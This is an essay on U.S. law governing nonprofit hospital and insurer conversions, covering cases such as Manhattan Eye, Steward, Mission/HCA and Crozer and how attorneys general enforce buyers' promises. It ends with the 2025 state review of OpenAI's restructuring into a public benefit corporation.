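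By December 1999 about twenty states had passed or were considering laws on hospital conversions, as Judge Bernard Fried noted in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999). Nebraska's law, for example, directs the attorney general to examine how the board chose its buyer, whether it took expert advice and whether anyone had a conflict of interest.

### May a charity give up its hospital?

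A fair price does not settle whether a charity may stop doing what its founders set it up to do. California's Court of Appeal faced that question long before the wave of conversions, in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). In 1971, the nonprofit that ran a Catholic hospital in Los Angeles had agreed to lease the hospital to a hospital company for 25 years, with options for 20 more. The rent would be at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. The nonprofit planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor parts of the city.

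In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the trial court allowed the lease, but the appeal court reversed. Presiding Justice Kaus began with the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which listed several purposes, and read all of them as depending on a hospital. The nonprofit had also run a hospital continuously since 1927, raised money from the public for it and described itself to the tax authorities as a hospital. It therefore could not keep its assets and run only clinics. It had to run a hospital or pass the assets to the successors named in its articles.

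Kaus was willing to assume that the clinics were a desirable use of charitable money, but he considered that irrelevant because the articles determined what the nonprofit could do. This approach gives donors strong protection. But if free clinics would have helped more poor patients than the hospital did, the ruling protected the stated purpose and harmed the people it was meant to serve. A board in that position needs a lawful way to change the nonprofit's purpose, which cy pres can provide if the original purpose no longer makes sense.

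The court also stopped the hospital's board from using the money to pay pensions to nuns. The order that had staffed the hospital claimed $16 million for its members' past work, and the board settled by promising $200 a month to every member over 70. The pensions would initially have cost $309,600 a year for 129 sisters. The sisters had donated any work the hospital had not already paid for, and many of those covered might never have worked there. The courts held that the board could not give away charitable assets to settle a claim with no reasonable basis.

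In *Kelley v. Michigan Affiliated Healthcare System* (1996), a Lansing hospital system wanted to put its hospital into a joint venture with Columbia/HCA, then the largest for-profit hospital chain. A Michigan trial judge ruled that state law did not allow the system to commit charitable assets to a profit-making business. The ruling does not bind other judges, but on its reasoning a charity could not make such a deal lawful by keeping a share of the business, as OpenAI's nonprofit later did on a far larger scale.

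### The eye hospital on East 64th Street

New York's courts gave the fullest account of how a charity should decide to sell. Under the state's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law, a charity that wants to sell substantially all of its assets must persuade a judge that the terms are fair and reasonable to the charity and that the sale will promote its purposes. The attorney general is a party to the case.

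Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital was a leading specialty and teaching hospital with valuable buildings on the Upper East Side. In October 1998 a group of its doctors wrote to the board to complain of mismanagement. The board's president, Lindsay Herkness, asked one of them to have the letter withdrawn and said that if the doctors gave him a hard time, "I'm going to sell the hospital." In January 1999 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center, offered to buy the property.

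Herkness hired an investment bank to advise on the hospital's future and agreed to pay it 1 percent of the value of any transaction. The bank reported that the hospital's land was very valuable but its business was worth nothing. In February the board voted to sell. It eventually accepted $41 million from Sloan Kettering and a property developer, less than both the appraisers' estimates of $46 million to $55 million and a competing bid of $44 million. The bank stood to earn about $410,000 from the sale. The board planned to close the hospital and spend most of the proceeds on clinics in poorer neighborhoods, but it had not studied the clinic plan before it voted.

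Two other hospital groups were willing to keep the hospital open. Continuum Health Partners offered to cover all its losses for five years and invest up to $15 million. Lenox Hill Hospital offered at least $3 million a year for ten years. The bank's representative refused to meet Continuum when he learned that lawyers from the attorney general's office would be there.

After a thirteen-day hearing, Fried refused to approve the sale. He found the terms unfair because the price covered only the land. Other hospitals' offers showed that the working hospital also had value, as did its name. He also found that the sale would not promote the hospital's purposes, because the board decided to sell first and then looked for a new mission to justify it. He held that directors must first try to preserve a charity's mission, and that abandoning it should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort".

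This test is more flexible than Kaus's in California. A New York board can adopt a new mission if it honestly concludes that the old one is no longer needed or affordable. But it must reach that conclusion before it decides to change the mission, and a judge will examine how it did so. This seems the better rule because it lets charities adapt but makes it hard for directors to treat a rising land price as a reason to change a charity's purpose.

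The attorney general's opposition and the approval statute made a great difference. In May 1999 the hospital's doctors had sued to stop the sale, and the same judge, Fried, dismissed their suit because they had no standing. As he recalled in *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear, & Throat Hosp* (2006), he added that he could not call the board's decision irrational or in bad faith. Six months later, when the hospital had to prove its case and the board's records were in evidence, he took a very different view of that decision.

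The refusal also saved the hospital. Lenox Hill took it over in March 2000 and agreed to keep it running as an acute care hospital at the same site. But the rejected contract led to a dispute, because it could have required the hospital to pay the buyers up to $1.6 million for their expenses if a court refused the sale. In 2004 New York's highest court held that judges must apply the same test to such clauses as to the sale itself. Without that rule, a board could agree to a clause that made rejecting a sale expensive for the nonprofit.

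### Who owns a small town's hospital?

Some states objected to where the money from a sale would go, not to the sale itself. In 2001 Banner Health, a nonprofit based in Arizona, decided to sell 27 hospitals and nursing homes in seven states and spend the proceeds on its hospitals in Arizona and Colorado. The attorneys general of New Mexico, North Dakota and South Dakota objected that the money belonged to the communities that had built the facilities, according to Consumer Reports' *Keeping the Trust* (2013). Banner sued all three.

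South Dakota did not try to stop the sales. According to *The Charitable Trust Doctrine Lessons and Aftermath of Banner Health*, an article co-written by Banner's lead lawyer, Patrick Coffey, the buyers in the state were local or regional health systems, and all four buyers in the two Dakotas were nonprofits. Nonprofits would still own the hospitals and nursing homes, but the communities would lose the value of what they had donated. Residents of Gregory, for instance, had given $400,000 toward their hospital.

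In *Banner Health System v. Long* (2003), a federal judge asked South Dakota's Supreme Court whether Banner's assets could be subject to a charitable trust that nobody had put in writing. Justice Sabers, writing for a unanimous court, said they could. He rejected the attorney general's broadest theory, that a trust arises automatically whenever a donor's purpose is narrower than the corporation's. But he held that a court could impose a trust if the state proved that Banner had unjustly enriched itself or breached a duty to the communities it served.

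Sabers also limited what a charity can do by amending its own articles. One of Banner's predecessors had promised in its articles that if it dissolved, its assets would go to the towns where they were located, but it removed that promise in 1993. Sabers held that a court could impose a trust on gifts made before the amendment if the change had affected other people's rights. He reasoned that donors would have no protection if charities could erase such promises at will.

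The state had won a useful rule but still had to prove its facts, and it settled. The South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Larry Long and Banner Health Reach Settlement Agreement* valued the settlement at almost $3 million. That included $600,000 Banner had already transferred to the buyers in 2002 and about $500,000 in debts it forgave. The new cash came to $1.825 million, all for health and elderly care in the affected towns.

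### The insurer that Maryland refused to let go

Maryland blocked a sale, going further than the states that bargained over a Blue Cross plan's price. CareFirst, which insured people in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia, planned to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for about $1.3 billion. In March 2003 the state's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the plan. He found that CareFirst's board had not properly tested the price or considered its nonprofit mission, and he objected to the large bonuses executives would receive.

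Larsen could have approved the deal on the condition that WellPoint pay more, as Mendoza had in effect done in California. He rejected it instead, so CareFirst remained a nonprofit and still is one. The legislature then passed a law setting out CareFirst's duties as a nonprofit, since nonprofit status alone does not make an insurer serve the public.

The decision shows that a state may protect a charity's control of its business through an official other than the attorney general. But Maryland gave up a health foundation that would have been one of the largest in the country to keep a nonprofit insurer that might or might not behave differently from a commercial competitor.

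### Foundations in place of hospitals and insurers

The 2001 survey by Grantmakers in Health, an association of health foundations, counted 139 conversion foundations with $15.3 billion in assets. A census by Sabrina Niggel and William Brandon, published in *Health Affairs* in 2014, found about 300 with roughly $26 billion, but it used a broader definition, so the difference between the counts does not measure growth exactly. The money is very unevenly spread. According to *Health Philanthropy*, from the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy, California's foundations at one point held more than half of the national total, largely because of the Blue Cross settlement.

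The two foundations created from Blue Cross of California make more than $200 million in grants a year, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*, and one of them, the California Endowment, now has more than $3 billion in assets. But such foundations often have much looser purposes than the organizations they replaced. Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations* describes grants for widely different causes under "a broad interpretation of the word 'health'".

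Whether the public lost anything in exchange depends on how the businesses' behavior changed after they converted. Mark Hall and Christopher Conover studied several states where Blue Cross health plans had converted. According to *In This Issue*, a summary in *The Milbank Quarterly*, they found little evidence that premiums had risen faster than the general trend or that plans had become much stricter about whom they insured. Doctors and hospitals suffered most, because the converted plans demanded larger discounts. Hall and Conover called their evidence imperfect.

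The economist Leemore Dafny found less reassuring results in a later study, *Does It Matter If Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (2019), which compared premiums across local markets to examine Blue Cross conversions in 11 states. Where the converting plan had a large market share, both it and its competitors raised premiums afterwards. Elsewhere, she found no such increase. A dominant nonprofit may therefore have been holding prices down, a benefit that a foundation's grants do not replace for people who pay the higher premiums.

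Karen Joynt and colleagues (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. The researchers found no difference in death rates among Medicare patients or in the share of poor patients treated. Because the hospitals were not chosen at random, those that converted might have changed anyway. The comparison also provides little information about the effects on a town whose only maternity ward closes.

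Nonprofit status did not guarantee charity. Congressional investigators estimated that in three states about 57 percent of nonprofit hospitals spent less on care for the poor than they would have owed in taxes as businesses, according to The American Prospect. If such a hospital converts at a fair price, its community may be better off, with tax revenue from the hospital and a foundation to pay for care.

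The exchange was therefore easiest to justify for insurers that already behaved like their commercial competitors. In California, the public received $3.2 billion for an insurer whose original mission had largely disappeared. The exchange was much harder to justify for Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, which was still doing what its founders intended. A foundation can pay for eye surgery, but it cannot easily rebuild a teaching hospital after the surgeons have left and apartments have replaced the building.

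## Do buyers keep the promises made to attorneys general?

Hospital buyers in Massachusetts, North Carolina and Pennsylvania mostly kept promises to spend a fixed sum or to wait a few years before selling. They broke or disputed promises to keep services going at hospitals that were losing money or short of staff. By the time officials went to court, the promise had often nearly expired or the buyer was close to bankruptcy.

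There seems to be no national count of how many buyers comply, and these sales are well known partly because they went badly. But one of the buyers, Steward Health Care, also kept its promises at several hospitals until the promises expired.

| Hospitals | Buyer | Promise to keep them running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caritas Christi (six) | Steward, 2010 | Three years, plus two with conditions | Kept; Steward went bankrupt in 2024 |
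| Morton | Steward, 2011 | Ten years | Kept when the state last reported, in 2015; still open in 2024 |
| Quincy | Steward, 2011 | Ten years, or about seven if it lost money | Closed after three |
| Mission | HCA, 2019 | Ten years for listed services | Awaiting trial |
| Crozer (four) | Prospect, 2016 | Ten years | Two closed by 2024, the rest in 2025 |

### Caritas Christi: promises that ran out

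Caritas Christi was a Catholic hospital system in eastern Massachusetts with large debts, old buildings and underfunded pensions. In 2010, after a four-year search for a partner or buyer, it agreed to sell to Steward, a new company owned by the private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to sell them within ten years. According to Brookings' *Lessons from the collapse of Steward Health Care*, state officials considered the offer fortunate because few buyers would accept Catholic rules such as the ban on abortion.

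The price was about $495 million, but it consisted of pension obligations and debts that Steward took on, so there was no money for a new foundation. Attorney General Martha Coakley concentrated on how Steward would run the hospitals. Her office's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) lists the terms, some of which Caritas had already negotiated. Steward's main promises were:

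- to keep all six hospitals open for three years, and for two more unless a hospital had lost money two years running and had gone through an 18-month review and six months' notice;
- to spend or commit $400 million on the system within four years, or give any shortfall to a charity that the attorney general chose;
- for three years, not to sell the company or any of the hospitals, offer shares to the public, or borrow money to pay its owners;
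- to maintain free care for the poor, and not to cut psychiatric beds while the promise to keep the hospitals open lasted;
- to pay $1.5 million for five years of monitoring by the state.

Coakley also obtained the right to enforce the most important promises herself, because Caritas would have neither the staff nor the money to do so after the sale. Her staff then checked compliance by sending Steward requests for information and follow-up questions, according to the office's *Interim Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2013).

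Steward did well by these measures. In its final *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015), the office found that Steward had closed none of the six hospitals and had spent or committed $423 million. Much of the evidence came from Steward, but a hospital closure would have been public knowledge.

The spending promise did not specify where the money had to come from. *Steward Health*, a teaching case (Kane 2024), reports that Steward borrowed it. Cerberus put in $245.9 million at the start and no cash after that, while Steward's debt grew to about $456 million by the end of 2015. In the final monitoring report, the attorney general noted Steward's financial difficulties and warned that it might be a challenge for the company to satisfy its lenders and investors. But Steward had kept its promises to Caritas, and the monitoring was ending.

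In September 2016 Steward announced that it would sell its hospital buildings and land to Medical Properties Trust, a real estate company, and rent them back. Its press release, *Steward Receives $1.25 Billion Investment from Medical Properties Trust* (2016), said the deal "Returns Initial Investment". Cerberus received a $484 million dividend, about twice what it had invested. The Massachusetts hospitals owed $107 million in rent in 2017, compared with $42 million in debt payments in 2015.

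The ban on selling the hospitals had expired in late 2013. In 2010 members of the public had asked Coakley to extend it to seven years, which would have kept it in force until late 2017 and probably covered the property sale. She declined because Caritas's board had negotiated a three-year ban, a limit no other bidder had offered, and because she knew of no disruption from earlier changes of hospital ownership in the state. Her reasoning was understandable at the time, but her decision left Cerberus free to take its money out while the hospitals still needed it.

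Maura Healey was attorney general when Steward sold the property and governor when the company collapsed. She said she "did all that I could do", according to The Boston Globe's *Mass. Gov. Healey defends her record on Steward Health Care crisis* (2024). The newspaper's investigation blamed years of lax state scrutiny. By 2016 Healey could no longer enforce the ban on sales, but Steward had also promised to cooperate with the attorney general's inquiries as if it were still a charity, and Coakley's statement gives no end date for that promise.

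### Quincy: a ten-year promise that lasted three

Steward bought four more Massachusetts hospitals in 2011 and made longer-term promises about two of them. At Morton Hospital it agreed to provide "substantially the same scope of services" for ten years, including at least 14 psychiatric beds for elderly patients. It closed the children's ward and a home care service but kept the hospital and the 14 beds open, and the attorney general's office counted that as compliance.

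Steward also promised to keep Quincy Medical Center, which had gone bankrupt, open for ten years. If the hospital kept losing money, Steward could close it from about October 2018. Steward had to give at least 18 months' notice, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Steward's closure of Quincy Medical Center may violate agreement*. In November 2014, Steward announced that Quincy would close by the end of the year, less than 60 days away.

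Coakley's office waived the promise in a January 2015 settlement, after the hospital closed. In return, Steward agreed to run an emergency facility in Quincy until the end of 2016 and to offer urgent and primary care there until October 2018.

Steward reported spending or committing at least $43 million at Quincy, more than the $34 million it had promised. The projects it planned included a maternity surgery suite and a renovated lobby. Spending on a building is easy to audit, but it does not guarantee that the hospital will still be open three years later.

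### Mission Hospital: what does "discontinue" mean?

Mission Health, a nonprofit based in Asheville, North Carolina, sold its hospitals to the for-profit chain HCA in 2019 for $1.5 billion (Jones, *New Attorney General Says He Will Keep Fighting HCA in Court*). HCA agreed that for ten years it would not stop providing a list of services at Mission Hospital unless a local advisory board consented. The promise weakens in 2029, when HCA may stop a service if the hospital lacks the qualified staff to provide it.

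The sale seemed well supervised. It had an independent monitor, and each year the hospital's chief executive attested that the listed services had been "continuously offered". Dogwood Health Trust, the foundation that received the proceeds, could enforce the promise. The attorney general could send Dogwood a notice and, if it failed to act within 40 days, sue on its behalf.

Attorney General Josh Stein sued HCA in December 2023, alleging that emergency and cancer care had declined so badly that the company had broken its promise. The North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) sets out the evidence. The hospital's own cancer doctors saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023. Federal inspectors found "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health and safety, partly because of incidents in 2022 and 2023.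 A nurse testified that one or two nurses sometimes had to look after 20 to 40 patients in a new part of the emergency department.

HCA replied that it had promised only not to eliminate a service completely. When Stein's office claimed that the hospital had stopped treating adults with complex blood cancers, HCA answered that it had treated at least four such patients in 2023. The company told WHQR (*Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA*, 2024) that it continued to meet, and often exceed, its obligations.

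Judge Julianna Earp ruled on July 27, 2026, that both readings of "shall not discontinue" were reasonable and that only a trial could settle which one the parties had meant. The negotiators had known about the problem in August 2018, when Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted wording that would keep services roughly as they were and HCA insisted on a literal list. Paulus gave in, writing that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal."

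A lawyer in the attorney general's office also noticed the problem during the review. She told colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services "at current levels", and that the contract did not say so. The office obtained several other changes to the contract but left this clause alone. HCA now argues that the attorney general knew what the clause meant and should not be allowed to claim otherwise. Earp left that argument for trial as well, partly because the attorney general himself may not have shared the lawyer's view.

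The attorney general won one important point when Earp held that a hospital "provides" a service only if patients can actually get it. HCA had argued that supplying rooms, equipment and staff was enough, whether or not independent doctors chose to work there. A buyer under this kind of contract therefore cannot excuse a lack of cancer care by saying that the doctors left.

The promise on emergency care was more specific, requiring care "generally consistent" with the hospital's existing trauma program, which followed national standards for treating serious injuries. Those standards allow no more than two patients per nurse in intensive care. HCA's witness said the hospital had exceeded that limit less than four times a month in 2023. Earp thought a court could still find that this was too often, so even here the word "generally" left the question open for trial. She dismissed a separate claim,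 about gaps in ear, nose and throat surgery, because the attorney general had identified no evidence for it.

Jeff Jackson, who succeeded Stein as attorney general in 2025, has continued the case. According to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*, the court had not set a trial date after the July ruling. By then, seven and a half of the promise's ten years had passed.

### Crozer: a clear promise from a failing owner

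When Prospect Medical Holdings bought Crozer Health, a four-hospital system in Delaware County, Pennsylvania, in 2016, it agreed not to close any of the hospitals or make substantial cuts for at least ten years. A court made those conditions part of the sale, according to KYW Newsradio's *Pennsylvania sues Prospect Medical Holdings for breach of contract*.

In 2022 a plan to sell Crozer Health to ChristianaCare, a nonprofit, fell through, and Prospect tried to turn Delaware County Memorial Hospital into a psychiatric facility. The attorney general's office and a local foundation went to court to stop the conversion. Fierce Healthcare's *Prospect Medical Holdings agrees to sell Crozer Health in 9 months* reports that the parties eventually settled, giving Prospect about nine months to sell the whole system. The settlement could not guarantee a buyer.

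By October 2024 Prospect still owned Crozer and had closed two of the four hospitals. Attorney General Michelle Henry sued Prospect and its former parent company, asking the court to forbid further cuts and appoint a *receiver*, an outside manager who would run the system (*AG Henry Sues Prospect Medical Holdings over Breach of Contract*, 2024). Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, and Crozer's last two hospitals closed that spring, about a year before the promise was due to expire.

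Pennsylvania had most of what North Carolina lacked, including a plainly worded promise and a judge's order. The state still could not keep the hospitals open, because the company could no longer afford to keep its promise.

### Why a court cannot easily keep a hospital open

Attorneys general have strong legal remedies, but an order to run a hospital is much harder to enforce than an order blocking a sale. Steward accepted in 2010 that money would not make up for a broken promise, and that Coakley could ask a court for *specific performance*, an order to do what it had promised. Judge Morgan could stop the Hershey sale by forbidding the trustees to sign anything. To obey an order to keep a hospital open, a company has to pay suppliers, recruit nurses and persuade doctors to stay, every day for years.

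A court cannot force nurses and doctors to work at a hospital it has ordered to stay open. If too many leave, staying open may endanger patients. Fines for disobeying the order would come out of the same account as wages, so they could make the hospital fail sooner.

Bankruptcy makes enforcement harder still. A bankrupt company can abandon many contracts that cost it too much, leaving the other side with a claim for money, like the company's other creditors. The bankruptcy judge also has to consider the rest of the business. When Steward asked to close Carney Hospital and Nashoba Valley Medical Center in July 2024, Judge Christopher Lopez called the decision "painful" but allowed the closures. He said keeping the hospitals open "threatens the entire hospital system in Massachusetts", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge approves Steward's plan to close 2 Massachusetts hospitals*. Carney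 alone had lost $14.7 million in five months, before interest and taxes.

The promise to keep Carney open had expired in 2015, so the state could rely only on its general rules. Governor Healey pressed Steward to obey a regulation requiring 120 days' notice of a closure, WBUR reported (*Gov. Healey says Steward Health Care must give 120-day notice*, 2024). Both hospitals closed on August 31, 36 days after Steward announced its plan. The state advanced $30 million in Medicaid payments to protect the other hospitals while Steward looked for buyers, according to GBH's *Judge greenlights 30m state payments to Steward hospitals* (2024).

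### Would refusing the sale have been worse?

Attorneys general reply that approving a sale with weak promises may be better than letting a hospital close. Massachusetts Attorney General Martha Coakley made this argument in 2010, when she found that without a sale the Caritas hospital system would probably have to close at least one hospital and leave the pensions of some 13,000 current and former employees underfunded. The system's debts, pension gap and overdue repairs came to almost $1 billion, which she thought no nonprofit in the state could take on. She also pointed out that every acute care hospital Massachusetts had lost in the previous twenty years had belonged to a nonprofit or a public body.

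Events partly support Coakley. All six Caritas hospitals stayed open for nearly ten years, until a flood closed Norwood Hospital in 2020. Carney closed in 2024. The other four, along with Morton, passed to new operators after the bankruptcy. If she had refused the sale, some of the six might have closed a decade earlier.

Coakley also had good reason not to demand much longer promises to keep every hospital open. Such promises could force the whole system to support one or two failing hospitals until all of them were in trouble. They also make buyers offer less or make fewer other commitments.

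But Coakley's reasons apply much less to restrictions on taking money out. A longer ban on selling the property would not have required Steward to run a hospital that nobody used. It might have deterred Cerberus, since a private equity firm needs a way to recover its investment, and Caritas had no other good offer. But Coakley could have asked for a ban on payments to Steward's owners until the hospitals were profitable and the rent or debt was affordable. Cerberus could have accepted that condition if it expected its forecasts to hold.

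The argument also doesn't justify unclear wording. If HCA had refused to guarantee services at their 2019 levels, Mission's board and the attorney general would have known before the sale what they were getting. They could have accepted less, bargained over particular services or looked for another buyer.

### How to write promises that last

Buyers kept promises best when the promises named something an outsider could count, such as 14 psychiatric beds or $400 million. For a service like cancer care, a contract could set a minimum number of specialists and a maximum wait. A buyer may neglect whatever these measures leave out, but that is still better than spending years in court over the meaning of "discontinue".

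A promise should last until the danger it guards against is likely to have passed. Private equity owners often plan to sell within ten years, so a three-year ban on sales covers the period when they are least likely to do so. A promise could last until the hospital has made money for several years, or until a new owner has taken on the same obligations. Steward had agreed to pass its unexpired promises on to any successor, but few were still in force by 2024.

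Reports are useful only if the state can compel them. In 2014 Massachusetts regulators began fining Steward $1,000 a week for withholding its audited accounts. *Enforcing AG agreements with hospital* (2014), a blog post, put the total at $12,000. A company that took in well over a billion dollars a year could ignore fines that small, and Steward was still withholding audited accounts in 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, a law the state passed after Steward's collapse lets officials demand financial statements from large private equity investors as well. It also expands monitoring after a sale.

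Money set aside at the start would probably help most, because it does not depend on the buyer staying solvent. In Coakley's enforcement agreement, Steward's own subsidiaries guaranteed its promises, though they were likely to fail when it did, and Cerberus guaranteed nothing. Running Carney for two more years would have cost about $70 million at the rate it was losing money in 2024, roughly a seventh of the dividend Cerberus received. If Cerberus had put that amount in a protected account, the state could have used it to keep Carney open while looking for a new owner, or to pay for other care nearby.

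Steward promised to follow Catholic rules and agreed to pay $25 million to a charity named by the archdiocese if it stopped because the rules had become too burdensome. It did not agree to a similar payment for closing a hospital.

A right to undo the sale would be hard to use, though it sounds stronger than any of these terms. Steward no longer owned its hospital buildings after 2016, so Massachusetts could not simply have taken them back from it. Someone also has to be ready to run the hospitals, and the charities that sold them usually shut down. Mission Health changed its name the day after the sale and began winding up its affairs. A state that wants this option has to name a future owner in advance and stop the buyer from selling or mortgaging the property in the meantime. In OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, by contrast, the charity survived and kept the power to choose the company's directors.

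## What did Delaware and California obtain from OpenAI in 2025?

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a company that the nonprofit would partly own but no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed a revised plan to proceed in October 2025. Under that plan, the nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors and to stop the release of an AI model, and it received about 26 percent of the company's stock. It gave up its right to all profits above a fixed cap and lost direct control of the ordinary business.

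### The structure before the change

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its certificate of incorporation dedicated its property "irrevocably" to developing artificial intelligence for the public's benefit. According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave it $137 million in cash, but by 2019 its leaders thought building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take about $10 billion. They moved the staff and the research into a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors.

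The nonprofit's board controlled this subsidiary directly. Investors had to accept that the mission took precedence over profit, and OpenAI capped what they could earn. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, put the cap at 100 times the money invested. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days after most employees threatened to quit. Critics concluded that the board had no real control over the company. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that the nonprofit was stronger afterward because it had added five independent directors and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. The rules probably did improve, but investors and employees had also learned that the board's most important decision could be overturned.

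On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a *public benefit corporation* (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable programs in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said investors would supply as much money as it needed only in return for conventional shares. The nonprofit would have ended up much like the foundations that replaced Blue Cross of California, with a large endowment and little say in the business.

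### A year of review

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review that October, when the public knew of the plan only from press reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. On December 6 one of his deputies asked OpenAI how it would move assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*.

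In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent California Attorney General Rob Bonta the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets to private profit. It asked him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits. The coalition cited the 1990s as a precedent, when California required health insurers converting to for-profit status to fund new foundations. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a separate campaign that month called Not For Private Gain, run by a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups, asked the attorneys general of both California and Delaware to block the plan.

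The coalition had lost confidence in OpenAI's board and wanted the nonprofit's assets transferred to other charities, while Not For Private Gain called for the existing nonprofit to stay in charge. An attorney general could hardly satisfy both, since a nonprofit that gave away all its assets would have nothing left with which to control the company.

On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The subsidiary would still become a PBC and drop its profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many successful AI companies.

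Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) made four main arguments:

- The plan was not a conversion, because the nonprofit would stay in control. The hospital and insurer cases were therefore poor precedents, and some of them rested on statutes that apply only to health care.
- The nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial interests in the subsidiary. It had received those interests in 2019 at a fair value set by an independent appraisal, and nobody had diverted them.
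- Employees and investors may profit from a charity's subsidiary without breaking tax law. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.
- OpenAI needed the change to compete. Many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon.

The lawyers' first argument was correct when they made it, but only because OpenAI had changed its plan after the coalition wrote. The second was incomplete because control of a leading AI developer is valuable to a charity whose purpose is to make AI benefit everyone, whether or not that control is listed among the charity's financial interests. The letter also addressed only briefly the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps, which the nonprofit was about to exchange for stock.

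Lovely thought the fourth argument contradicted a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted in its October 2024 funding round. Both could be true, since a company can raise all it wants in one round even if some investors stay away. OpenAI had a plausible case for simpler shares but a weaker one for abolishing the caps, which Zingales thought did little to hinder fundraising.

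Not For Private Gain objected in May that the revised plan still weakened the mission because directors of a PBC would have no primary duty to advance it. The directors would have a reason to listen to the nonprofit if it could dismiss them, but the law would still require them to weigh stockholders' profits.

The review turned to chatbot safety in September, after news reports linked chatbot conversations to suicides. Bonta and Jennings met with OpenAI and wrote to its board on September 5. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They told the board that its charitable mission required safe products and that they would enforce that requirement. They also reminded it that the restructuring plan "is subject to review", according to *Too Much Chatter?* by the lawyers Singer, Stempson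 and colleagues (2025).

Bonta said that OpenAI had a reason beyond its users' safety to improve ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls and worked on software to estimate users' ages. On October 27, the day it signed its agreement with California, it announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. Concern about lawsuits and bad publicity could also explain these steps. But the attorneys general's letter shows how a state can use a pending transaction to bargain over products that its charity law does not directly regulate.

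OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection on October 28, and OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalization, the same day. The restructuring also needed Microsoft's consent. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

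### How much of the reversal did the states cause?

OpenAI credited both attorneys general, along with "civic leaders", for its decision in May to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides had reasons to give this account, since OpenAI still needed the states not to sue and elected officials like to report successes.

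The states had a powerful threat because a lawsuit could have been very expensive for OpenAI, even if OpenAI eventually won. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to invest $30 billion but could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

But OpenAI's leaders had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in control, since control by a friendly board protects managers from outside buyers, as it did at Hershey. In February 2025, Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI who was suing it, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover.

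Investors did not seem to mind the reversal. SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed", and Altman called the compromise good enough for investors to keep funding OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Without the attorneys general, OpenAI would probably have carried out its December plan, but abandoning it was not a large concession.

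The attorneys general's influence is easier to see in what changed between May and October. In its May letter, OpenAI already offered the nonprofit the power to appoint and remove directors and to approve a sale or a change of mission. It also expected the directors to balance the mission against profit in everything they did. The October agreements barred directors from weighing profit against the mission on safety issues, kept the safety committee inside the nonprofit, and required public reports and regular meetings with the states. None of these terms helps managers fend off a takeover, and some resemble what Not For Private Gain had proposed in May. The most likely explanation is that the attorneys general insisted on them.

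### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The stake was worth about $130 billion at a company valuation of about $500 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

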